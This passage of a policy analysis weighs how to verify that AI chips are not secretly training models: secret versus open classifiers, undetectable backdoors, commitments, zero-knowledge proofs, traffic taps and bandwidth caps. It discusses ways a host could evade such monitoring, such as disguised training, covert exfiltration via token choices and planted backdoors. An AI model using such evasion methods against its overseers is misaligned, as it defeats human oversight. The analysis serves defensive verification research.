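Software companies, model developers and verifiers all want to run something secret on another party's machine. The table compares their positions.

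| | Proprietary code | Model weights | Verification classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Often megabytes | Up to hundreds of gigabytes | About 1.3 megabytes for the 400-tree forest |
| Copying from answers | Varies with the program | A rough copy is feasible, an exact one very hard | Easy for simple classifiers, harder for forests |
| Harm from one leak | Lasts until the next effective update | Lasts as long as the model is valuable | Lasts until replacement, but may allow a large hidden training run |
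| Is the leak noticed? | Often, when cracked copies circulate | Sometimes, when a thief sells access | Probably not |
| Legal remedies | Copyright and licences | Licences and deposits | Penalties for a company, little against a state |
| Attacker | Hobbyists, criminals, rivals | Rivals, criminals, states | An AI developer or a state |
| May the user demand to inspect? | Seldom | Seldom | Very likely |

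The verifier's main advantage is that its classifier is small. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, about 100,000 times as much as the forest. The whole forest fits inside a TEE or a sealed machine, so the verifier never has to run a disguised version on an untrusted chip. The failures of weight disguises therefore don't show that a classifier inside protected hardware can be read. They would matter if a verifier used a classifier as large as a language model.

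The verifier also has more ways to hide a forest than a neural network. In *Model-less Is the Best Model*, Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2024) note that ordinary code obfuscation is hard to apply to a neural network's structure and parameters. They built a tool that turns phone models into C++ programs, partly so that code obfuscators can work on them. A forest needs no such tool because it is already a collection of if-then rules. However, the obfuscation must still hide the forest's thresholds from a host that watches the program run.

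The verifier is also better placed than a company that sells a model to limit what the host learns from answers. The company has to give customers useful answers, which Collapse uses to collect data for its last step, but the verifier can encrypt every label. Encryption protects the classifier less than it would protect the company's model, though, because the host can train its own version of the classifier on recordings of its own chips.

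Stolen weights do lasting damage because the thief can use, adapt or sell the model at almost no further cost, and the developer can't take it back. A verifier can replace a stolen classifier, but that won't undo a large training run that the host has already used the stolen one to hide.

The theft itself may leave no evidence in any of the three cases. *CloakLM* describes an attack that rebuilds a model by tapping the link between a server's processor and its GPU, which leaves no trace in the system's logs. Software companies and model developers may still find out later, because a thief usually has to use the stolen software or model publicly to profit from it. Fingerprints rely on that public use, since inspectors can query a stolen model only if it is available to them. A host, however, has no reason to run a stolen classifier where anyone else can see it.

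This also weakens legal remedies. The licence for Meta's Llama models requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission, but Cheng and colleagues note that Meta can enforce this only if it can recognise models derived from its own. A regulator could make it an offence for a company to read the classifier and could demand a deposit in advance, but to punish the company or keep the deposit, it would have to prove that the company had read it. A state that suspects a treaty partner would face the same problem, with no court to compel the partner to cooperate.

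The attacker is also stronger than in most commercial cases. Designers of weight disguises usually assume the attacker is a device owner who wants a free copy of a model. Here, the host may be a state with intelligence services, and it has more at stake than the price of a licence.

A host has a stronger case for inspecting the classifier than people have for inspecting the closed software they routinely run. A customer who dislikes a closed model can choose another, but a host usually can't choose a different verifier, and the classifier receives data from some of the host's most sensitive machines. Allowing the host to inspect the classifier would conflict directly with keeping it secret.

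### Which lessons carry over

The most useful lesson for a verifier is that a secret is weaker when the attacker has something similar. For weights, that is a public base model, and for a classifier it could be a published forest or one the host trains itself. A verifier that slightly retrains a published forest makes the same mistake as a developer who fine-tunes a public model and expects a disguise that takes little computation to hide the result. Training from scratch on different features would help only up to a point, because the underlying physics stays the same.

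Changing the disguise without changing the secret can also help the attacker. Collapse works by comparing several versions of the same matrix. A host that received a newly obfuscated copy of the same forest every month could similarly compare the copies for whatever stayed the same. This is another reason to change the classifier itself with each update.

Academics publish attacks on weight disguises, so a model developer can learn that its scheme is broken and replace it. A verifier that keeps its protection secret would lack this advantage and would have to rely on attackers it hires. They would need to study the protection in full and have time to design new attacks, since testing ArrowCloak with only known attacks would have made it look safe.

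The test results for disguised weights don't carry over directly to a classifier. A thief is satisfied with a copy that is right 90% of the time when the original is right 91%, but an evader needs to find the original's mistakes. Fine-tuning on correctly labelled data makes a thief's copy more accurate on ordinary inputs, but it doesn't reproduce the original's mistakes and may remove them. A disguise that leaks an approximate copy could therefore fail to protect a model from theft and still give a classifier some protection from evasion. The amount of protection depends on how often a disguised workload that fools the copy also fools the original, which the studies of weight disguises don't measure.

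## How can the host trust a classifier it may not read?

The host can limit how much a hidden classifier sends out and can check the classifier's verdicts after the verifier retires it. Neither measure gives complete assurance, because even an expert with the whole classifier could miss some backdoors. The best compromise seems to be for the host to read all of the code and examine the hardware, while the verifier keeps only the forest's thresholds secret.

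### What the host has to fear

One fear is that the program might spy on the host by using its measurements to answer a question the host never agreed to. Harack and colleagues give the example of a secret test that checks whether the host's AI model recognises a certain camouflage pattern, which could reveal a weakness in the host's military. The nine signals in the running example are too coarse for that, but they could show whether the chips were unusually busy the night before a military operation. The program could then disguise the answer as a "training" label.

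The verifier might also use the program to accuse the host falsely. One line of code could make the program report "training" on a chosen date, giving the verifier a pretext for an inspection. The host would struggle to prove bad faith, because classifiers written in good faith also raise false alarms.

Finally, the program might contain a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone who knows its key change the label by altering the input slightly. A verifier that owned the sensor could use a backdoor to make inference look like training, while keeping the sensor's readings within normal noise of the host's own. A host that helped train the classifier could use one to make training look like inference.

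### Backdoors that inspection can't find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier, then secretly sells applicants advice on which digits of the requested amount to change so that the bank approves the loan.

They define such a backdoor precisely. Let *h* be an honestly trained classifier that outputs 1 or −1, and let *g* be the backdoored version. Whoever holds the key can turn any input *x* into a very similar input *x*′ such that

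*g*(*x*′) = −*g*(*x*).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish *g* from *h*. This definition has a white-box version, in which the tester can read the classifier, and a black-box version, in which the tester can't.

Goldwasser and colleagues show how to use digital signatures to plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in any classifier. A signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored classifier checks whether the least significant digits of the input form a valid signature on the rest, and reverses the label if they do. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original.

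A common type of signature has 512 bits, which would fit into the lowest two bits of the 270 readings in a telemetry window. Nobody can control a chip's power draw that exactly, so the attacker would have to write the bits into the readings, for instance through the sensor. Someone who can read the classifier will easily find the signature check, as *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out.

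The white-box result is more troubling and concerns random Fourier features, a method that draws random directions, measures each input along them with cosine waves, and fits a simple classifier to the results. A dishonest trainer can follow this method exactly, on the agreed data, and tamper only with the random draws. An inspector would have to solve a variant of LWE, the problem of solving noisy equations, to tell the tampered draws from honest ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of random weights.

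These proofs cover few practical classifiers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that they apply only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Later work covers arbitrary networks but relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies backdoors that even unlimited computing power wouldn't reveal. None of the white-box proofs seems to cover random forests, but nobody seems to have proved that forests are safe either.

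A verifier doesn't need such sophisticated methods to plant a trick in a secret classifier. An ordinary line of code is enough, because the host can't read it. The white-box result matters mainly for open classifiers, where reading the code would expose a crude trick but might miss a subtle one planted by either side. The parties therefore need to control how the classifier is made as well as inspect it once it is finished.

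Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that several parties generate the random numbers together. In the running example, each side could commit to a random number, and the sum of the two would determine every random choice in the training. Neither side could control the sum if the other was honest. Both could then separately train the forest on the agreed recordings and check that they got identical files. This would leave manipulated recordings as the main way to plant a backdoor. But the host can't repeat a secret forest's training without learning the forest.

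### The case for an open classifier

In Rahman and Tajdari's white-box scenario, the developer steals the classifier. Between rival states, theft may be unnecessary. Each state would probably refuse to install a program it couldn't inspect, so the host would receive the classifier under the agreement. If so, white-box evasion is the normal case, and the system has to rely on physical signs of training that are expensive to disguise, though this may not stop a host with enough money and time.

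The argument is weaker when the host is a regulated company. The law could require the company to run a program it may not read, and a court could appoint someone to examine the program on its behalf.

The most detailed open design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that would hold each AI chip and a small secure processor. All data and instructions going to or from the chip would pass through this processor, which could block anything that broke the agreed rules.

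Several features are meant to protect the owner. The owner could compile each update from the open-source code, so nobody could secretly add an unpublished function. The processor would accept an update only if enough of the authorised parties had signed it, and it would send nothing out without the owner's permission and review. If the parties later tried to impose harsher rules, the owner could return to basic ones, such as a limit on how many chips may work together.

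FlexHEG can be open partly because many of its rules are exact. A host gains little from knowing that the processor counts operations or limits cluster size, because this doesn't help it exceed the limit unnoticed. But a forest classifier that infers training from power draw makes mistakes, and a host that can read the classifier can look for them.

But the design isn't ready. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues were still uncertain how secure such chips could be. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if manufacturers built the mechanism into new chips, replacing the older chips used for the most advanced AI would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of the work. Adding the mechanism to existing chips would be faster, but it would be easier to defeat.

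### Why full disclosure gives the host a test bench

A host that has the whole classifier can test disguises on it, running a full day of readings through the forest in seconds. Encrypted labels, signed readings and query limits would no longer slow this search, and the verifier would see none of the failed attempts.

Harack and colleagues describe the same difficulty for programs that check a developer's algorithms. The verifier can't easily convince the host that its checking program is reasonable without showing all of it, but a host that has seen the program can prepare code that passes the check but defeats its purpose. They expect the two sides to negotiate over what to show each other, but don't know how the negotiations would end.

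If the classifier is a forest, the host could read and approve the code that collects the readings, computes the features, runs the trees and outputs a verdict. The verifier would hide only a table of about 1.3 megabytes that lists the feature and threshold for each test.

This division removes some of the host's fears. A table of thresholds can't open a network connection or search a disk. If the approved code doesn't give the forest the date, the table can't contain a trigger to accuse the host on 1 May. It can still contain a trigger that depends on the readings, and the verdict can still carry information. The division also reduces the verifier's secrecy, because the host learns which features the forest can use.

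### What nuclear inspectors have tried

Nuclear inspectors have faced a related problem for decades. They want to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but the radiation measurements that would prove it also reveal how the warhead works. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurements, compares them with agreed criteria and shows only whether the object passed.

According to Close (2001), the inspectors must be confident that the displayed answer reflects the hidden measurement, and the inspected country, or host, must be convinced that the device can't release its secrets. Arms-control specialists use "authentication" for the process that satisfies the inspectors and "certification" for the one that satisfies the host.

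The United Kingdom and Norway built such a device. Hoibraten (2011) describes a gamma-ray detector connected to a control unit, which shows a green light if the detector finds the material and a red light if it doesn't. Hoibraten warns that an information barrier is "only as good as the level of trust placed in it". The partners agreed on a deliberately simple design with cheap commercial parts, and each country built a prototype. They first field-tested the prototypes in June 2009 at a mock dismantlement site in Norway, according to the UK government (2010). Norway played the nuclear-armed host, the United Kingdom played the inspector, and a cobalt source stood in for the nuclear material.

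Certification can also undermine authentication, because a host that examines a device has a chance to alter it. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes how the New START treaty between the United States and Russia handled this. Inspectors who brought their own radiation detectors had to send them 30 days in advance. The host could spend up to eight hours partly dismantling them, with the inspectors present, and stored them between uses. The treaty permitted only simple neutron counters, and inspectors mainly checked that these responded to a known source.

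Vavrek and colleagues propose a stronger check. Before handing over a device, the inspectors run it through a secret sequence of random settings and record the results. When they get it back, they repeat the sequence and look for differences larger than chance would explain. On a gamma-ray detector, the check exposed both attacks the researchers tried. One attack added about 10% to the counts during an inspection to hide the removal of 10% of a weapon's nuclear material. Checking the analysis code would have missed this attack because the altered instructions were in a separate software library.

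Even so, nuclear experts have not solved the problem. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, write that almost thirty years of work had produced no widely accepted system, partly because it is hard to show that a device has no hidden switches. They built an information barrier around the 6502, a 1970s processor. It has only about 4,200 transistors, and nobody would have designed it with such spying in mind. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) avoids digital chips in the barrier because inspectors can't yet examine every part of a modern one. A logistic classifier's ten numbers would suit a 6502, but the forest's table is about 20 times larger than the memory the processor can address directly.

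The nuclear precedent mostly supports openness. An information barrier hides the host's data from the inspectors, but both sides know how the device works and which criteria it applies. No nuclear system seems to let the inspectors hide the criteria from the host. The closest parallel is Vavrek and colleagues' secret test sequence, which leaves the device open to examination.

The host could still certify the machine and its public code before the verifier loaded the secret table, so the examination couldn't reveal the table. The verifier could then run secret test windows through the machine to check that the host hadn't altered it.

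### Sending one bit a day

If the machine sends one single-bit verdict a day, the verdicts can carry at most 365 bits a year, or about 46 bytes. At that rate, leaking a 140-gigabyte model would take about three billion years. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take less than nine months, so the host must also make sure that the machine never receives anything so small and valuable.

The cap covers only the verdict. A rigged machine could also signal by sending the verdict a little early or late, varying its power use, or sending no verdict. The host can release every verdict at a fixed hour, shield the machine, and treat a missing verdict as a fault.

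Encryption makes the cap harder to enforce. The verifier wants to hide the verdict from the host, but ordinary encryption turns one bit into a much longer random-looking message, and a rigged program could put stolen data there instead. Two codes a day would avoid this:

1. The verifier chooses two random 128-bit codes for each day, one meaning "training" and the other "not training", and stores them in the machine.
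2. It gives the host a hash of each code, a short fingerprint from which nobody can work out the code. The two hashes come in random order.
3. At the end of the day, the machine outputs one code. The host lets it leave the building only if its hash is one of the two.

The host doesn't learn which verdict the code stands for and can't replace it with the other code, which it has never seen. The machine can send only one of two messages, so it conveys one bit.

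### Committing now and revealing later

The verifier can still make a false accusation with a one-bit verdict. To discourage this, it can commit to the table before using it by giving the host a hash of the table combined with a random number. When the verifier retires the table, it publishes the table, the random number and the meaning of each daily code. The host then checks the hash and runs the table on its stored readings to see whether the verdicts match. For 10,000 chips and a table that lasts 30 days, the host would need to store about 234 gigabytes of readings.

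Arms-control researchers have proposed similar commitments for lists of warheads. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) combines hash functions from an American and a Russian family, so neither country has to rely on the other's standard. Harack and colleagues warn that the committed information may be false and that a long delay postpones finding this out.

Delay is also the main weakness here. If the verifier makes a false accusation in the first week, the host may wait three more weeks for the evidence that clears it. The agreement could require the verifier to reveal the table immediately after any serious accusation, but a host could then provoke alarms to collect tables. Each revealed table helps the host design its next disguise, especially for LoRA.

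Publishing the table might not expose a subtle backdoor. The host could make small random changes to the readings that led to an accusation and check whether the label changes back. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence of this kind, but it needs a bound on how much the trigger alters the input. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender will add can design a trigger that still works.

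### Proving a verdict without revealing the classifier

A zero-knowledge proof could give the host some evidence at the time of the accusation. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. The verifier would construct a proof that the committed table, applied to these readings, gives the label "training", and the host would check it.

To build the proof, the verifier rewrites the calculation as a long list of equations between whole numbers. It then shows that it knows values that satisfy all the equations and match the commitment, without revealing those values. The verifier therefore can't invent an accusation or secretly switch to a harsher table.

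*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that such proofs take milliseconds to seconds to check but much longer to produce. Proving one pass of a 13-billion-parameter language model over 2,048 tokens took almost 15 minutes. Proving a single step of LoRA training took two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

A forest should take far less computation to prove than these neural networks. It makes about 3,000 comparisons per window, while the language model's pass takes around 50 trillion arithmetic operations. A comparison needs more equations than a multiplication, but not enough to close that gap. The verifier also wouldn't have to prove every label, only enough flagged windows to justify an accusation.

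The proof shows that the verifier used the committed table, but not that the table is fair, so a dishonest verifier could commit to a rigged table and still produce valid proofs of its verdicts. Harack and colleagues suggest that assessors from neutral countries might get more access to secret code and data than the other side would. Such assessors could read the table before it goes into use, if the verifier trusted them not to leak it and the host trusted them to report anything suspicious.

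### Opening nine devices out of ten

The host could also check a random sample of devices itself, as it could with garbled circuits, a method cryptographers call cut-and-choose. Suppose the verifier delivers ten sealed devices. The host picks nine at random, takes them apart, and puts the tenth into service unopened. If the verifier has rigged one device, the host has a 1 in 10 chance of putting that one into service. If the verifier has rigged two or more, the host is certain to open at least one of them. A verifier that rigged one device in each monthly delivery would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of going undetected for three months.

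These figures assume that the host recognises a rigged device when it opens one. That is reasonable for a hidden radio transmitter or extra code, but less so for a few biased thresholds among 80,000. The effect on secrecy depends on what the devices contain:

| Contents of the ten devices | What the host learns from nine | What it still can't check |
|---|---|---|
| The same classifier | The classifier in use | Whether the tenth device really matches |
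| Ten different classifiers | Nine relatives of the classifier in use | The tenth device and its classifier |
| Hardware and public code only | Nothing secret | The tenth device, and the table that the verifier loads later |

If all ten devices hold the same classifier, the host's examination reveals what the seals were meant to hide. If the classifiers differ, the host doesn't see the one in use, but it gains nine similar ones on which to test disguises. A disguise that it designed before opening them has at most a 1 in 10 chance of getting past all nine and then being caught by the tenth. Disguises that the host tunes to the nine might be caught by the tenth more often, depending on how much the classifiers differ. The verifier therefore needs ten classifiers with different blind spots for every delivery, nine of which the host will see.

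The host can avoid this loss by sampling the machines before they hold any classifier. It can search nine of ten empty machines for transmitters and unexplained memory, and both sides can then seal the tenth. After that, the verifier loads its committed table in a format that the public code checks. If the verifier rigged the table, the host may not find out until the table is retired.

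## What can verifiers use instead of a secret classifier?

Instead of using a secret classifier, a verifier could check records at random, re-run some of the host's work in a sealed facility, or limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. A verifier that keeps the classifier could replace it so often that a stolen copy soon loses value. Re-running work would give the strongest evidence, but nobody seems to have built the complete system. Bandwidth limits are closer to being ready and work even if the host knows every detail, but they stop only large training runs.

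### A public method with a secret sample

The verifier can publish its whole method and keep secret only the random numbers that determine which records it will examine. The host commits to its records before the verifier selects any, so that it can't alter them later. The verifier generates new random numbers for each check. This fits Kerckhoffs's principle, because leaked numbers are useless for the next check.

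If a share *p* of the records show a violation and the verifier draws *n* records, the sample contains at least one violation with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses this formula to show how few records a verifier may need to check. If 1% of records show a violation, 300 samples have a 95% chance of including at least one. The total number of records hardly matters, so 300 samples work about as well for the 28.8 million windows that 10,000 chips produce in a day as for a single server. If only 0.1% of records show a violation, the verifier needs 3,000 samples for the same chance.

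These figures apply if the verifier recognises any violation it sees. The table shows how the 95% changes if the verifier relies on an imperfect classifier.

| How the classifier treats violating records | Chance of detection with 300 samples |
|---|---|
| Recognises all of them | 95% |
| Recognises each one half the time, independently | 78% |
| Recognises either all or none, with equal probability | 48% |
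| Recognises none, because the host has found a blind spot | 0% |

The 78% figure comes from putting 0.5% into the formula instead of 1%. It is probably too optimistic, because a host that uses one disguise for all its training will tend to get the same result from the classifier every time. In the 48% case, the classifier still recognises half of all violations on average, but for any one host it recognises either all of them or none. Repeating the check every day for a week would leave a host in the 78% case with about a 1 in 37,000 chance of escaping, but a host whose disguise fools the classifier would still escape every time. Random sampling therefore stops the host from hiding training in records that nobody will check, but it doesn't help with training that the classifier can't recognise.

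False alarms are a problem here, as they are with the encrypted spot checks. The forest in the running example would raise about nine false alarms in 300 windows, which would hide the one or two flags from real training. The formula is useful only with a check that almost never flags an honest host.

Small jobs are likely to go undetected anyway. A three-hour LoRA job on one chip fills 360 of the day's 28.8 million windows, so a sample of 300 windows would have a 0.4% chance of including any of them.

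Sampling needs no new technology, and the host has to reveal only the records the verifier draws. That is easy to accept for coarse telemetry but not for users' prompts or a model's weights. The host could also leave forbidden work out of its records, and sampling those records would not reveal it.

### Recording a cluster's traffic

A network tap, which copies the data passing through a cable, could give the verifier a complete record of what enters and leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, describes a tap designed for every data cable between a data centre and the outside world.

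When a user's prompt arrives, the data centre removes the encryption that protected it on the internet and passes the prompt through the device. A component called an active warden overwrites the parts of each data packet's header where the host could hide a message, such as port numbers. The replacement values come from random numbers that the host and the verifier generate together. The warden also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so their timing can't carry much of a message either.

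The device then hashes the contents of a fixed number of packets and sends only the hash to the verifier. It also hashes the chips' answers as they leave through it. The host stores the prompts, the answers and a table that links each hash to its data. Months later, the verifier can pick a hash and require the host to send the matching data to an isolated facility. The facility re-runs the job and checks whether the result produces the same hash.

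Neither side has to trust the other's processors. A splitter made of fused glass fibres gives the host a copy of everything the device sends to the verifier, so the host can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else leaves. Both sides can inspect the splitter because it contains no electronics.

Hashes can still reveal very short messages. If the device hashed each token of an answer separately, the verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing many packets together.

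Storing the traffic would be affordable. In a data centre with 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, a year of traffic would fill an estimated 1,260 petabytes at most. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

### Re-running a sample in a sealed facility

Cankaya's system overview explains how the isolated facility could work. The recording stage is similar, but the taps could surround groups of a few hundred chips instead of a whole data centre. The host also writes a manifest, which lists what each stretch of hashes represents. The facility stands inside the host's data centre, so confidential data never leaves the site, but guards and sensors prevent either side from tampering with it. A check has six steps:

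1. The verifier picks hashes at random and sends its choice into the facility over a one-way cable.
2. The host supplies the data behind those hashes and the details needed to repeat the job exactly, such as the weights, the software versions and how many requests the chips processed together.
3. At least three computers check the data against the hashes and the manifest. The host trusts one of them, the verifier another, and a third party the third.
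4. Each computer repeats the job and compares its result with the recorded one.
5. Each computer then judges whether the job was permitted, for example by checking that it was inference on an approved model.
6. The computers compare verdicts. A verdict leaves the facility only if they agree, and both sides receive a copy.

If the host can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check. If a repeated job gives a different result, the host may have lied or a machine may have malfunctioned, so the two sides have to investigate. They also investigate if the computers disagree.

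The verifier learns only hashes and verdicts, but the host has to bring weights, code and users' data into a room containing the verifier's equipment. Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits from this room could matter. A rigged computer could leak one bit by deliberately disagreeing with the others, so the agreement would need a limit on faults.

The host can see the classifier in this system, because the host's computer has to run the program that classifies each job. The verifier keeps secret only which hashes it will choose. However, as with stored telemetry, the verifier can later run a newer program on old records.

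Re-running is also much more precise than classifying power readings. If the host declares training as inference, re-running the declared inference won't reproduce the recorded answers. But a host could declare its inference honestly and train in the time left over. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their device doesn't directly prevent this. The device is meant to stop a secretly trained model's weights and answers from leaving the data centre, which would make the model much less useful.

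The host might still smuggle results out inside ordinary answers. Repeating a job on different hardware can change a few tokens through rounding, so a check that tolerates these differences leaves the host some freedom to choose tokens. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this freedom at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 busy chips, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. Repeating jobs exactly would remove this freedom, and Cankaya argues that exact repetition is possible if the host logs how it ran each job. The verifier would also have to block hidden radio links and signals sent through the power lines.

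To rule out hidden training, the verifier has to show that the declared work used up the chips' capacity. The energy limits described earlier could help, because re-running provides the trustworthy record of permitted work that they lacked.

Stock exchanges and military networks already use similar taps, but the fingerprinting device exists only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while one data-centre cable can carry 100 gigabits per second. Checking declared training would be harder, because the verifier would need to tap the much faster cables between chips or enclose an entire training cluster. Baker and colleagues list suitable taps and small, jointly secured computing clusters among the things researchers still have to develop. Scher and Thiergart, who also work at MIRI, estimated in 2024 that a data centre both sides trust would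 take one to six years. Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the facility, but they are still slow to produce.

### Capping the bandwidth between groups of chips

Large training runs need far more communication between chips than inference does. Scher and Thiergart suggest exploiting this by dividing a data centre into pods of 128 chips. The chips in a pod would keep their fast connections, often 400 gigabits per second or more, but the pod could exchange only about one megabit per second with the outside.

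They base this cap on Meta's Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters. In one common training method, each pod has a copy of the model and works on its own share of the data. After each step, the pods average their gradients, the numbers used to update each weight. At two bytes per gradient, a pod must send and receive about 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. For inference, a pod needs to receive only about 85 kilobytes of text per second, roughly 1.5 million times less.

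Researchers have found ways to narrow this gap. In some experiments, groups of chips trained separately for 100 steps or more before exchanging results. In others, compression made the gradients about 100 times smaller. If both methods worked together, each pod would exchange 8.1 gigabytes about every ten minutes. Under the cap, the same exchange would take 18 hours, so training would still be about 100 times slower.

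The host could instead train within a single pod, which needs no outside connection. But a run that takes 128 pods 90 days would take one pod almost 32 years. The host could also split one very large model across many pods, with each pod passing its intermediate results to the next. In Scher and Thiergart's example, the cap would limit training to 12.5 tokens per second. Even if compression made training 100 times faster, it would still be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's.

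None of this depends on a secret, so the host can know the cap and the reasoning behind it. The host has to admit inspectors and cameras and reveal its wiring, but not its code, weights or data. Scher and Thiergart rate the approach as highly feasible and think it could be ready in less than two years. The inspectors would also have to rule out hidden radio links, perhaps by enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

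The cap would make some permitted work difficult:

- **Loading models.** Loading the full Llama model through the capped link would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest a switch that restores the fast connection occasionally, for instance once every 48 hours.
- **Images, audio and video.** These need much more bandwidth than text, so many pods might have to produce only text.
- **Faster inference.** Cankaya and colleagues assume 2,000 tokens per second per chip, or 256,000 per pod. Without compression, those tokens would need over four times the capped bandwidth. The host would have to compress them or accept slower service.

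Opening the fast connection would let the host exchange all the pods' gradients in about 16 seconds. But at Llama's pace, each pod would have trained separately for about 28,000 steps since the last exchange. The experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite went up to 500 steps between exchanges.

Better training methods are a more serious threat. The estimate that training would be 100 times slower comes from multiplying results for different models and tasks, and Scher and Thiergart call it rough. It dates from November 2024, so anyone setting a cap now would have to recalculate it with newer methods. Scher and Thiergart also warn that developers may eventually use most of their computation to generate training data with existing models. A bandwidth cap would hardly slow that work, because it is inference. The cap also wouldn't affect small training jobs, including most uses of LoRA, because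 they would fit inside one pod.

Governments could also reverse the cap quickly. This makes it easier to accept, since a country can restore the fast connections if the agreement ends. But a country could also restore them to break the agreement openly.

### Replacing the classifier often

Each version of the classifier only has to stay secret until the next one arrives, as with updates to obfuscated software. The host reveals the same telemetry as before, but it must keep accepting new programs or threshold tables that it can't fully read.

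In little more than an hour, 100 chips could produce as many recordings as Rahman and Tajdari used. Inventing new disguises is harder because somebody has to think of each one, and 59 of their 93 distinct training workloads were disguised. A verifier that replaced its classifier every month would need a team to keep inventing disguises. It would also need new recordings when the host introduced new chips or software.

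The main risk is that successive versions share weaknesses, which could also happen with classifiers chosen at random each day. After one retraining, 57% of the white-box LoRA disguises still escaped Rahman and Tajdari's classifier. A disguise with a 57% chance of passing each version would have about a 0.1% chance of passing twelve independent versions, but still a 57% chance if they all had the same blind spot.

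Disguised LoRA is likely to exploit such a shared weakness. Gargiulo and Kulp explain that it scatters small weight updates among stretches of inference, so most of each window is real inference. Another forest trained on the same nine signals would face the same difficulty. Adding a current probe or measuring more often could help, but new sensors take longer to install than new software, and the host would see them.

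Tools for retraining a classifier exist, but no study seems to have tested a long series of replacement classifiers against a host that adapts to each one. Scher and Thiergart think a state could easily spoof many high-level measurements of chips unless inspectors also get temporary access to its code. For example, if training used 40% of a chip's capacity and inference used 20%, a host could imitate inference by training at half speed. Training would then take twice as long or need twice as many chips, which a state might well accept.

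With that access, inspectors would know that their recordings showed permitted jobs, so the host couldn't contaminate them with hidden training, as happened in Kimpson's test. Later readings would have to match these recordings, so the host would have a much narrower range of patterns to imitate. Inspectors could check the code again if they saw an unfamiliar pattern.

The host would have to reveal some of its most valuable secrets, at least to a few people. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site, with limited contact with their own government, until the secrets lost their value. Inspectors would also have to return whenever the host introduced a kind of job with a new pattern.
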